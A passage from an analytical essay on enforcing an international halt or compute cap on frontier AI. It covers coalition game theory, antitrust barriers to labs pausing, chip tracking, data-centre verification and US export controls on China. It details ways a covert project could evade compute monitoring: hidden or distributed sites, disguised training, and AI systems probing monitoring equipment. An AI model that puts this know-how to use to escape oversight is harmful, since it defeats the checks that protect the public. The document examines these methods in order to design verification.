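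A strict halt on AI looks more like the $100 club. A modest tariff might persuade a country without frontier companies to accept a compute cap, but probably not a government that expects to build superintelligence first and thinks it can control it.

The model also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate because governments have already changed trade law to forbid it. A small club could close off less of the world's market and would have more to lose in a trade war. The penalty discussed most often for AI is refusing to sell chips. Unlike a tariff, this costs the seller a sale, so the members best placed to impose it have a reason not to enforce the rule.

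### Waiting until enough states have joined

Many treaties contain a minimum-participation clause, which keeps the treaty from taking legal effect until a set number of states have ratified it. Suppose the clause in the ten-state example required all ten to ratify. Each state would then get 20 if it joined and 0 if it refused, because a single refusal would keep the treaty from taking effect, so all ten should join.

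But if one state refuses anyway, the other nine could write a new treaty without it and get 17 each, so the holdout has little to fear. The clause deters free-riding only at the number where the remaining members really would give up, which is four in this example. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than the clause required, which suggests that the clause usually helps states move together. Kyoto's clause did little to change anyone's behaviour. A conditional offer can also fail. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy on the condition that other rich countries adopt the same one. They declined, and it dropped the proposal.

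The clause suits a rule on AI better than it suits climate policy, at least between the United States and China. In a stag hunt, each side would restrain itself if the other did, but fears being the only one to do so. Because the clause binds neither until both have ratified, that fear no longer keeps either from signing. Once both are bound, each will fear that the other is cheating, which only inspection can address. Anthropic has made a similar offer, saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify.

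### How well does this fit AI?

In Barrett's model, two states that would both gain from cooperating can always sustain a treaty. The prospects are much worse with ten states, and worse still with 190. The British policy institute Chatham House reports that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Most other states have no frontier project, so they would give up little today under a cap on training runs. The coalition mainly needs them not to host someone else's project.

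The supply of chips is just as concentrated. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could prevent superintelligence without every country signing up. Scher and colleagues, from the same institute, state that a halt must extend to all countries. Both claims can hold if the coalition can stop countries that never signed from building superintelligence.

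The danger is also concentrated, unlike that of climate change, where one more polluter does only a little more damage. A single state that builds an uncontrollable superintelligence could undo everyone else's restraint. Suppose that in the ten-state example each state instead gets 30 if all ten comply and nothing if even one does not. No state can then gain by free-riding, because one that refuses goes from 20 to 0 and the others lose the benefit too. The remaining problem is a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated. It doesn't believe it will get the 30, so it sees complying as a pure loss.

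The other nine would lose 180 in total if that government went ahead, so they would have a strong reason to stop it. But they would face the same enforcement problem as at the start of this section, with higher stakes, and each would still prefer that somebody else dealt with it. Nordhaus left catastrophic thresholds out of the climate model and suspected that they would make coalitions less stable. A coalition might survive one country leaving, but not several joining and leaving.

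If the United States and China have the most at stake, they are the most likely to pay for enforcement without waiting for help, which is an advantage over climate policy. But it also means that nobody else can discipline either of them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that even a state with an 80% chance of winning the race may do better by accepting a treaty, if winning and doom are assigned plausible values. If equal terms don't attract the leader, the laggard can offer concessions. Chatham House is more pessimistic. It argues that the United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. It adds that middle powers worry about losing access to the technology and no longer want strict rules. It thinks a serious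 system may emerge only after a crisis.

Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. This is plausible, given how much those states depend on American or Chinese technology. But they assume the hardest step, which is getting the two governments to agree to lead the coalition together. The statements the two governments made in 2026 fall well short of such an agreement.

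### Penalties can drive members away

A coalition needs penalties to stop cheating, but a state that fears a wrongful penalty may decide not to join. Suppose that honest membership is worth 20 to a state, after the cost of complying, and that staying out is worth 0. Cheating would bring it another 30. Inspectors catch a cheater with probability q and wrongly accuse an honest member with probability p. A convicted state keeps its gains and pays a penalty, S. Honest membership is then the best choice only if

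30 / (q − p) < S < 20 / p.

The left side is the smallest penalty that deters cheating. The right side is the largest that an honest state will risk.

| Quality of inspection | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% of cheaters, wrongly accuses 5% of honest members | 55 | 400 |
| Catches 40% of cheaters, wrongly accuses 20% of honest members | 150 | 100 |

When inspectors are good, the coalition can choose from a wide range of penalties. No penalty works when they are poor, because any penalty large enough to deter cheats would also keep honest states out. Better inspection deters cheats and makes honest states more willing to join, while a harsher penalty deters cheats but discourages honest states from joining.

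Penalising outsiders as well can solve the problem in the second case. If staying out leaves a state 20 worse off, it will accept a penalty of up to 200 for cheating, so a penalty between 150 and 200 will work. But a coalition has to be fairly large before it can penalise outsiders this heavily, and membership is worth less while the coalition is small. If honest membership were worth only 2 at first, no penalty would work even with the good inspectors, because honest states would reject any above 40 and cheats would ignore any below 55.

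This suggests attracting members before threatening them. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which the best policy uses only rewards while few cooperate and switches to punishment once cooperation passes a certain level. The paper expresses doubt that real climate agreements could follow this advice, because punishment between states is so hard to organise.

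The usual reward for joining an AI agreement is a share of the technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to distribute AI resources to countries that are not at the frontier. But dividing the proceeds can cause quarrels. In Nordhaus's example, three members share 300 equally and decide by majority. Two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the two a better deal, and some majority can overturn any other division in the same way.

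### Why companies can't simply police one another

A handful of companies do most frontier work, so they could in principle agree to pause without any diplomacy. In the United States, such an agreement might be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree to limit output. Courts usually condemn such agreements "per se", which means without considering the reasons for them. An agreement among rivals to stop developing and releasing products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

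The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company should pause, and others should pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that rivals will stop. The risk is high if the companies sign a contract with one another, and somewhere in between if each contracts separately with the same auditor. Felstead argues that the commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work are also the evidence a court would use to prove an illegal agreement.

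A safety defence might not protect a company from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat the risk of extinction differently from the risk of badly designed buildings. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

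Uncertainty about antitrust law may already be limiting cooperation much more modest than a pause. The International Center for Law & Economics noted in its comments that a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only publicly released models, and suggested that antitrust concerns may constrain work on unreleased ones. Anthropic has asked for more clarity.

One possible way around the antitrust problem is a professional body for AI developers, like those for doctors and lawyers, whose ethical code forbids members to build unsafe systems. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that courts might at least weigh the benefits of such a code before ruling against it, provided it didn't directly affect prices or output. But a global rule would need a ban on training runs above a fixed size, which could meet that condition less easily than a vague duty of care.

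Congress could remove most of the antitrust difficulty by requiring developers to stop at a given threshold, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. A treaty that the United States wrote into domestic law would have the same effect. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and even without a new law they could say which kinds of pause they would judge on their merits. Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow, since companies could use a safety agreement as cover for ordinary collusion.

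## Would a breach be noticed in time?

A coalition can stop a forbidden AI project only if it discovers the project in time. With 10,000 H100s, a training run at the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP takes a little over two days, so inspectors might often discover such a run only after it ends. But companies have already trained models with more compute than that, and one more would not be a catastrophe. Building superintelligence in secret would probably take many runs and years of research, which would give inspectors more chances to detect it.

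*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the coalition's work into three tasks: finding existing AI chips, following every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and making sure that nobody uses the monitored chips for forbidden work. The paper compares eight proposals and finds that most concentrate on chips already under monitoring. A government determined to cheat would be more likely to use unmonitored chips.

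### Finding the chips that already exist

The simplest way to detect a breach needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which each country declares its AI data centres and lists the chips inside. Inspectors check that a random sample of those chips is there, and they install cameras to stop anyone removing chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up this register in under a year. The difficulty is political, because each government has to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable facilities.

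A government can leave a site off its list, so the coalition also has to compare the declarations with sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for large buildings.

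The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, reports that the project estimates the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly by using chip makers' customer records. This higher figure is plausible because governments can demand records that Epoch can't see, but it assumes that both governments investigate thoroughly. Even then, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips at today's numbers, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in under two hours if they were all in one place.

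Investigators can also look for the buildings. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Removing that heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. In a small sample, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that. Intelligence agencies may do better.

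The table shows their description of each size of site and how long its chips would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, assuming each H100 runs at half of roughly 10^15 FLOP a second.

| H100s at the site | What an observer could see | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power supply and cooling plant | Under 6 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or supermarket | 23 days |
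| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 7.6 months |
| 16 | Almost nothing | 4 years |

A site with 1,000 H100s could therefore reach the MIRI ceiling in about three weeks while looking like an ordinary commercial building. A higher ceiling is easier to police. Two of the eight proposals set the ceiling at 10^27 FLOP, which the same site would take more than 60 years to reach.

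Electricity records can help, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night and most businesses don't. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. If investigators wrongly suspected 5% of 1,000 such sites, they would have 50 innocent ones to visit. They would also need help from the local electricity company, which they are unlikely to get if the country's government runs the secret project.

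These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide. Plan A's scenario includes a covert Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric power station, where a large supply of electricity attracts no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. They add that several small sites can train one model together over a network, and companies are getting better at this. A coalition looking for one site with 50,000 chips could overlook ten sites with 5,000 each.

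### Following new chips from the factory

If the coalition tracks every new chip, hidden sites can't grow, and the coalition only has to find the existing ones once. Chip tracking is the strongest part of the system because so few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips.

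Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging until workers install it at a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient today, since the coalition could halt production at any factory it couldn't track. A secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build unnoticed, and they expect that to remain true for some years. They deliberately leave out law, commerce and sovereignty, so their finding isn't evidence that China or Taiwan would admit the inspectors. Smugglers could also divert chips in transit.

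A chip could also report its location by answering a coded message from a nearby server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracts the secret digital key that identifies the chip can put it in another device, which then answers while the real chip works somewhere else.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect their keys well enough to resist a major government. In 2024 they expected secure new chips to take at least two years. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof case might take one or two years to develop, plus another year to manufacture and attach to existing chips. Attaching it requires finding the chips first, so it can't replace the register.

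### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where the chips are also need to know what the chips are computing. The surest way to prevent a forbidden training run is to switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as a last resort when other monitoring leaves doubt. A halt could involve switching off many chips, but most proposals would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training.

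Inspectors could track how a site uses its compute. A site with 10,000 H100s running all year at half speed performs about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. A training run of 10^24 FLOP is only 0.6% of that, so inspectors who tried to rule one out by measuring total electricity use would need to know what more than 99% of the power was for. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, they could leave more than half of the power unexplained.

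Spot checks need much less precision. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that works roughly as follows:

1. Devices called network taps record the data passing between chips.
2. The site commits itself to a record of its work, so that it can't rewrite the record later.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the record at random.
4. A separate cluster with no outside connection re-runs those parts and checks whether the results match.

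Suppose the site divides its year's work into equal pieces, and the forbidden run takes up 0.6% of them. If re-running a forbidden piece always exposes it, checking 500 random pieces has a 1 − 0.994^500, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. This works only if the taps miss nothing and nobody can disguise training as something else. The coalition also has to keep sampling throughout the year, or it may not learn of a two-day run until months later.

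Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, far more than it takes to send a chatbot's answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. Each group could still serve customers, but many groups could not efficiently train one large model together. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing anyone's code.

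*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines on-chip security features, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. It finds a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies, but expects that cheaters could get around all three until engineers have built and attacked working versions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Alexander estimates one to two years for the monitoring technology in Plan A.

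*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that developers working on verification have mostly agreed on a basic design. The design adds devices to existing data centres and doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and starting government research programmes. Until somebody has tested such a site against skilled attackers, the coalition would have to rely on inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips.

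Verification devices must be designed to protect secrets. A device that let a rival copy a model would defeat its purpose, and governments would refuse to install it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes the aim as checking a developer's claims about computing resources, safety tests and other properties without exposing confidential information. The separate cluster for re-running work is one way to do this, because it can report whether two results match without releasing either.

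### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Taps and power meters only work in buildings where someone has installed them, so the coalition has to depend much more on people to find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, and note that interviews and intelligence work also have long precedents. Nobody knows how well any of these would work against a government determined to keep a secret.

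Whether a breach is noticed in time depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 18% with 20 people, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. A government can lower those odds by choosing loyal staff, isolating them and threatening their families. It could also use AI in place of some staff. The coalition can raise the odds by offering informants rewards and safe ways to leave the country.

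Scher and Thiergart also suggest training AI systems to refuse to help break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Such training would do little against a government that trains its own systems to obey it.

Several imperfect detection methods can be reliable in combination. If six methods each had an independent 40% chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 95%. Baker and colleagues describe their six kinds of evidence as largely independent. But one precaution can defeat several methods at once. A site under a mountain is hard to photograph, and if it is next to a dam, its power use looks normal too.

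### How far could a hidden project get?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that the coalition doesn't have to find every chip. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres. A project using the chips the coalition missed would be too small to pose much of a threat within a couple of years, though it could become dangerous over decades.

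Limited compute would slow a covert AI project, because researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. If that is right, the coalition would have years to find the project.

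Kokotajlo argues that if a covert project could succeed much faster, reaching superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the compute, the open projects could do it in a few months with theirs. Anyone who fears the covert project should therefore be even more alarmed by the present race. This is a good argument for some agreement, but it is less reassuring about a halt, because even a slow covert project would eventually overtake the halted open ones unless somebody found it.

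A covert project can also use other developers' discoveries. Plan A requires frontier companies to publish their research, and *AI 2040* imagines a public breakthrough in AI that learns on the job, which it concedes would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. Plan A's limits on algorithmic progress would reduce this problem.

The growing stock of chips under Plan A creates a different danger, however. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A company or government that took control of its own declared data centre might complete an intelligence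 explosion before inspectors understood what had happened.

Kokotajlo proposes continuously publishing the activity of research data centres, so that rival companies and governments can spot a violation immediately. With monthly audits, a violation could go unnoticed for a month. But publication helps only if the logs are accurate. Forethought warns that a cheater might use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment, and proposes that AI systems everywhere have guardrails against such work.

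Other critics object that even perfect equipment only produces evidence. An official still has to decide whether an odd reading is an accounting error or a secret project, and whether a new experiment is harmless. Kokotajlo shares some of this concern, and worries most that regulators will mistakenly approve something very dangerous, which more monitoring can't prevent.

### Algorithmic progress makes violations smaller

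Better algorithms let a cheater do the same work with fewer chips. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, work that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take

10^24 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 5 × 10^21 FLOP

after three years. That is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI agreement begins monitoring. The work would cross that line after about two years and seven months.

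The MIRI agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The next table shows how long those chips would take to train a model equal to one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The last column assumes that restrictions on research slow gains in training efficiency to twofold a year.

| Years from now | Sixfold improvement a year | Twofold improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years |
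| 1 | 8 months | 2 years |
| 2 | 40 days | 1 year |
| 3 | 1 week | 6 months |

A model of that ability is not superintelligent. The risk depends on how quickly a dangerous model would become small enough to train in secret, and nobody knows how much compute such a model needs. If it would take 10^28 FLOP today, the requirement would fall to 10^24 in about five years with sixfold annual progress, or about 13 years with twofold annual progress.

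The sixfold rate may not apply to a covert project, because it comes from a period when well-funded companies ran huge numbers of experiments, and a halt would stop most of those. One participant in the online discussion of Plan A claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which would mean that small projects gain much less from that progress. But better chips let the same training run fit in a smaller building, and better methods of linking distant chips make it easier to spread the run across several sites.

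### Could the rule limit ability instead?

A rule could account for better algorithms by limiting what models can do, however little compute they use. It would then need a measure of ability, such as perplexity.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower is better, so a rule would set a minimum. Inspectors could calculate the number cheaply and compare it across companies.

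But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. After a model learns to predict text, companies train it further with reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and gets rewards for success. This can make it much better at programming or research without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would therefore give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning. They could also game the measure, for instance by submitting a version they had deliberately made worse at prediction.

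Direct tests of dangerous abilities come closer to what governments care about, but Scher and Thiergart say the science of such tests is in its early stages. Inspectors must also be sure the model they test is the one the company uses. Secure hardware could prove that two models are identical, though existing chips may not be secure enough to convince a hostile government. A coalition could use ability tests to decide when to lower its compute threshold, but it would still need the threshold to stop a dangerous training run before it finished.

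### Restricting research

The usual remedy for a weakening threshold is to restrict the research that weakens it, as the MIRI agreement would. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted AI research kept secret, with limits on what experts may publish or teach, and pointed out that the United States has restricted information about military radar and nuclear weapons since the Second World War. The reader would eventually also forbid anyone to found an AI laboratory, fund an AI researcher or train to become one.

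These precedents show that governments can slow the spread of technical knowledge. They are less useful as models of verification, because the United States was policing its own experts and did not have to prove to the Soviet Union that research had stopped. The AI Futures Project replied that such limits on speech would probably also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether a company's safety claims are sound.

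Research is much harder to verify than chips, which have serial numbers, give off heat and come from one of 20 factories. The same mathematics may be useful for both weather forecasting and superintelligence, so an inspector who finds it still has to work out what the researcher intended. The 16 H100s that anyone is allowed to own could run about 250 experiments of 10^21 FLOP each in a year, enough to train a series of small language models and compare methods.

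The available methods for detecting a breach are mostly interviews, whistleblowers and checks on where AI researchers work. They are more likely to expose a large organisation than a few people with an idea. A government would struggle to hide that it employed several hundred well-known researchers. A company that can't publish, recruit or raise money for banned research will also do less of it.

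This could still cause a long delay. If a ban slowed algorithmic progress from sixfold to twofold a year, the 10^24 FLOP run would take more than six and a half years to fall below the monitoring line, instead of about two and a half. Forethought suggests other ways to keep improvements from helping covert projects, including improving security at the leading companies and favouring algorithms that work only with very large amounts of compute. Inspectors can check a data centre's security much more easily than what its researchers are thinking about.

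## Can denying chips and trade stop those who refuse?

When a state refuses to accept a rule on AI, or inspectors catch it breaking one, the coalition can respond without force by cutting off the chips and trade that state needs. How well this works depends on the state. Most countries buy all their AI chips abroad and have little to threaten in return. But the United States designs most of the world's AI chips and China refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, so either could badly hurt a coalition that tried to isolate it.

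### Where a holdout could lose its supply

The coalition can cut off supply at the same few companies that make it practical to track chips. ASML's most advanced lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Who could cut a holdout off |
|---|---|---|
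| Design | Nvidia and other American companies | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Rare-earth materials | Chinese refiners and magnet makers | China |

The United States appears beside Taiwan because its foreign direct product rule claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology. It still needs other countries' help. *The Wire China* (2025) reported that the Biden administration had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands over its 2022 export controls, and senators are still trying to make both countries match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

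Few goods are as easy to withhold as AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A coalition that controlled every supplier at any one stage could cut off a small holdout, which could not build that stage itself. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it virtually impossible for an outside country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware if the coalition includes the United States, China and their close allies. If China stayed outside, it could sell other holdouts its own chips, which are worse than Nvidia's but much better than nothing.

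### How long do existing chips last?

Cutting off supply doesn't remove the chips a holdout already owns. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that stock to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, but this would happen slowly. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors and memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. Even if every one of those faults had ruined a chip, which is a pessimistic assumption, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips a year and taken around seven years to halve.

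Outdated chips would hold a country back in an AI race, but they would do much less to keep it below a fixed limit on computation. Nvidia's chips improve quickly, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) examines the performance gap this opens for countries that can't buy the newest ones. But the chips a country already has still run as fast as before. A holdout that started with 10,000 H100s and lost 9% of them a year would still have about 3,900 after a decade. In six days, those could perform 10^24 FLOP, the maximum under the MIRI agreement. Even if algorithms became only twice as efficient each year, the gain would far outweigh the loss of chips.

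Denial therefore works best against a country that starts with few chips. The coalition has to persuade a country that already has many to give them up, or find another way to stop their use.

### How far has China's own production come?

China is trying to replace every foreign stage of the supply chain, and lithography is among the hardest to replace. Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China's new immersion lithography machines, which use a technology older than EUV, were still not ready for production in late October. Chiu adds that American and allied companies speed the machines' development by continuing to service equipment in China, and that Washington could stop this under existing export rules. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced processors on imported immersion machines by printing each layer several times, but this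 is slow and wastes more chips.

Money is less of a problem for China. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, quotes the historian Chris Miller as suggesting that China has probably invested the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, the big American subsidy law for chip factories, almost every year since 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a plan by China to spend about ten years catching up in chip production while using smuggled chips and copied advances to keep its models only a year or two behind.

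Some of China's apparent AI chip output came from Taiwan. According to congressional testimony cited by The Cipher Brief, Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about 2 million chiplets, the parts it assembles into Ascend processors. Each Ascend 910C uses two, so that was enough for about a million processors. China's own factories may have been further behind than its AI chip sales suggested.

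### The American attempt to deny China chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. These restrictions are the closest thing to a test of chip denial, although they were meant to keep China behind, not to enforce a treaty.

The controls lack most of the checks described in the last section. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that they depend on officials being able to verify how a buyer uses chips after a sale, detect chips diverted through other countries, and stop the buyer from renting equivalent compute. The controls provide none of these abilities.

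Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Cipher Brief describes one ring that reportedly bought $390 million worth of servers and sent them through Malaysia. That money would buy about 12,000 H100s at 2025 prices.

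These quantities are small beside the millions of chips in American data centres, so smuggling on this scale would not necessarily let China overtake the United States. It could still defeat a strict cap, because 140,000 H100s in one place could perform 10^24 FLOP in about four hours.

American prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million in H100s and slightly newer H200s. On the same day, President Trump announced that companies could sell H200s to China legally if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue, as FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reported.

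That reversal was part of a longer retreat. In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD had agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue in return for permission to sell less powerful chips to China. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, treats that agreement as part of a shift from technology policy to deal-making. In January 2026 the government began reviewing H200 exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

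Beijing had already started a security investigation of the weaker H20 that amounted to an import ban, and it kept out the H200 as well, according to the South China Morning Post. Chinese companies, however, reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, as AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes. The government seems to have been willing to let its companies fall behind for a while to give domestic chipmakers customers.

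### Renting chips abroad

A company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent it. Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally use American chips in many overseas data centres, because the rules covered shipments of hardware and not remote access. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed this on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main provisions:

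- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Exports of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
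- Factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is exempt from the controls.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance in one data centre or a set of linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. A coalition trying to enforce the MIRI ceiling would need a far lower limit, though this one may be sensible for slowing China's largest developers.

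The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented computing power to Chinese customers and that American investigators suspect of diverting chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) says the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. The department did not add Megaspeed to its export blacklist until 23 November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, describes reports that officials had paused their inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted them. Trump suggested another reason for the delay, that the commerce secretary may have held off on restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

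Both explanations fit the theory of penalties, since enforcement would have cost an American company sales or angered China. The blacklisting came about two years after the inquiry began, but a training run can finish in days.

### What did the controls achieve?

Lincicome (2026), in *The US Is Badly Losing Its Trade War with China*, argues that American trade restrictions since 2018 have barely changed China's trajectory and have cost American companies and consumers a good deal. This is too pessimistic about compute, if estimates by Rhodium Group are roughly right. They compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad:

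| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell and rent to China under supervision | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium expects a sixfold gap in 2027 if controls aren't strictly enforced. Strict enforcement would double it. After that, the gap depends mostly on how well China's factories do. China would end the decade with the same fivefold disadvantage under strict controls if its factories do well as under loose controls if they do badly.

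Doubling the gap matters less than it might seem, because better algorithms can make up for missing chips. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the rate mentioned earlier, half the compute can do the same work after about five months. At a twofold annual rate, this takes a year. These figures leave out the experiments that researchers can't run with fewer chips, so the true delay is probably somewhat longer.

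Denial may also encourage research into those algorithms. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China, and that Chinese developers adapted with models that need less compute. This is a partial success for the United States, but it would be worse for a coalition, because efficient methods spread and make a compute threshold easier to evade everywhere. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' parameters, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that chip controls can't stop a laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

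### How often do sanctions work?

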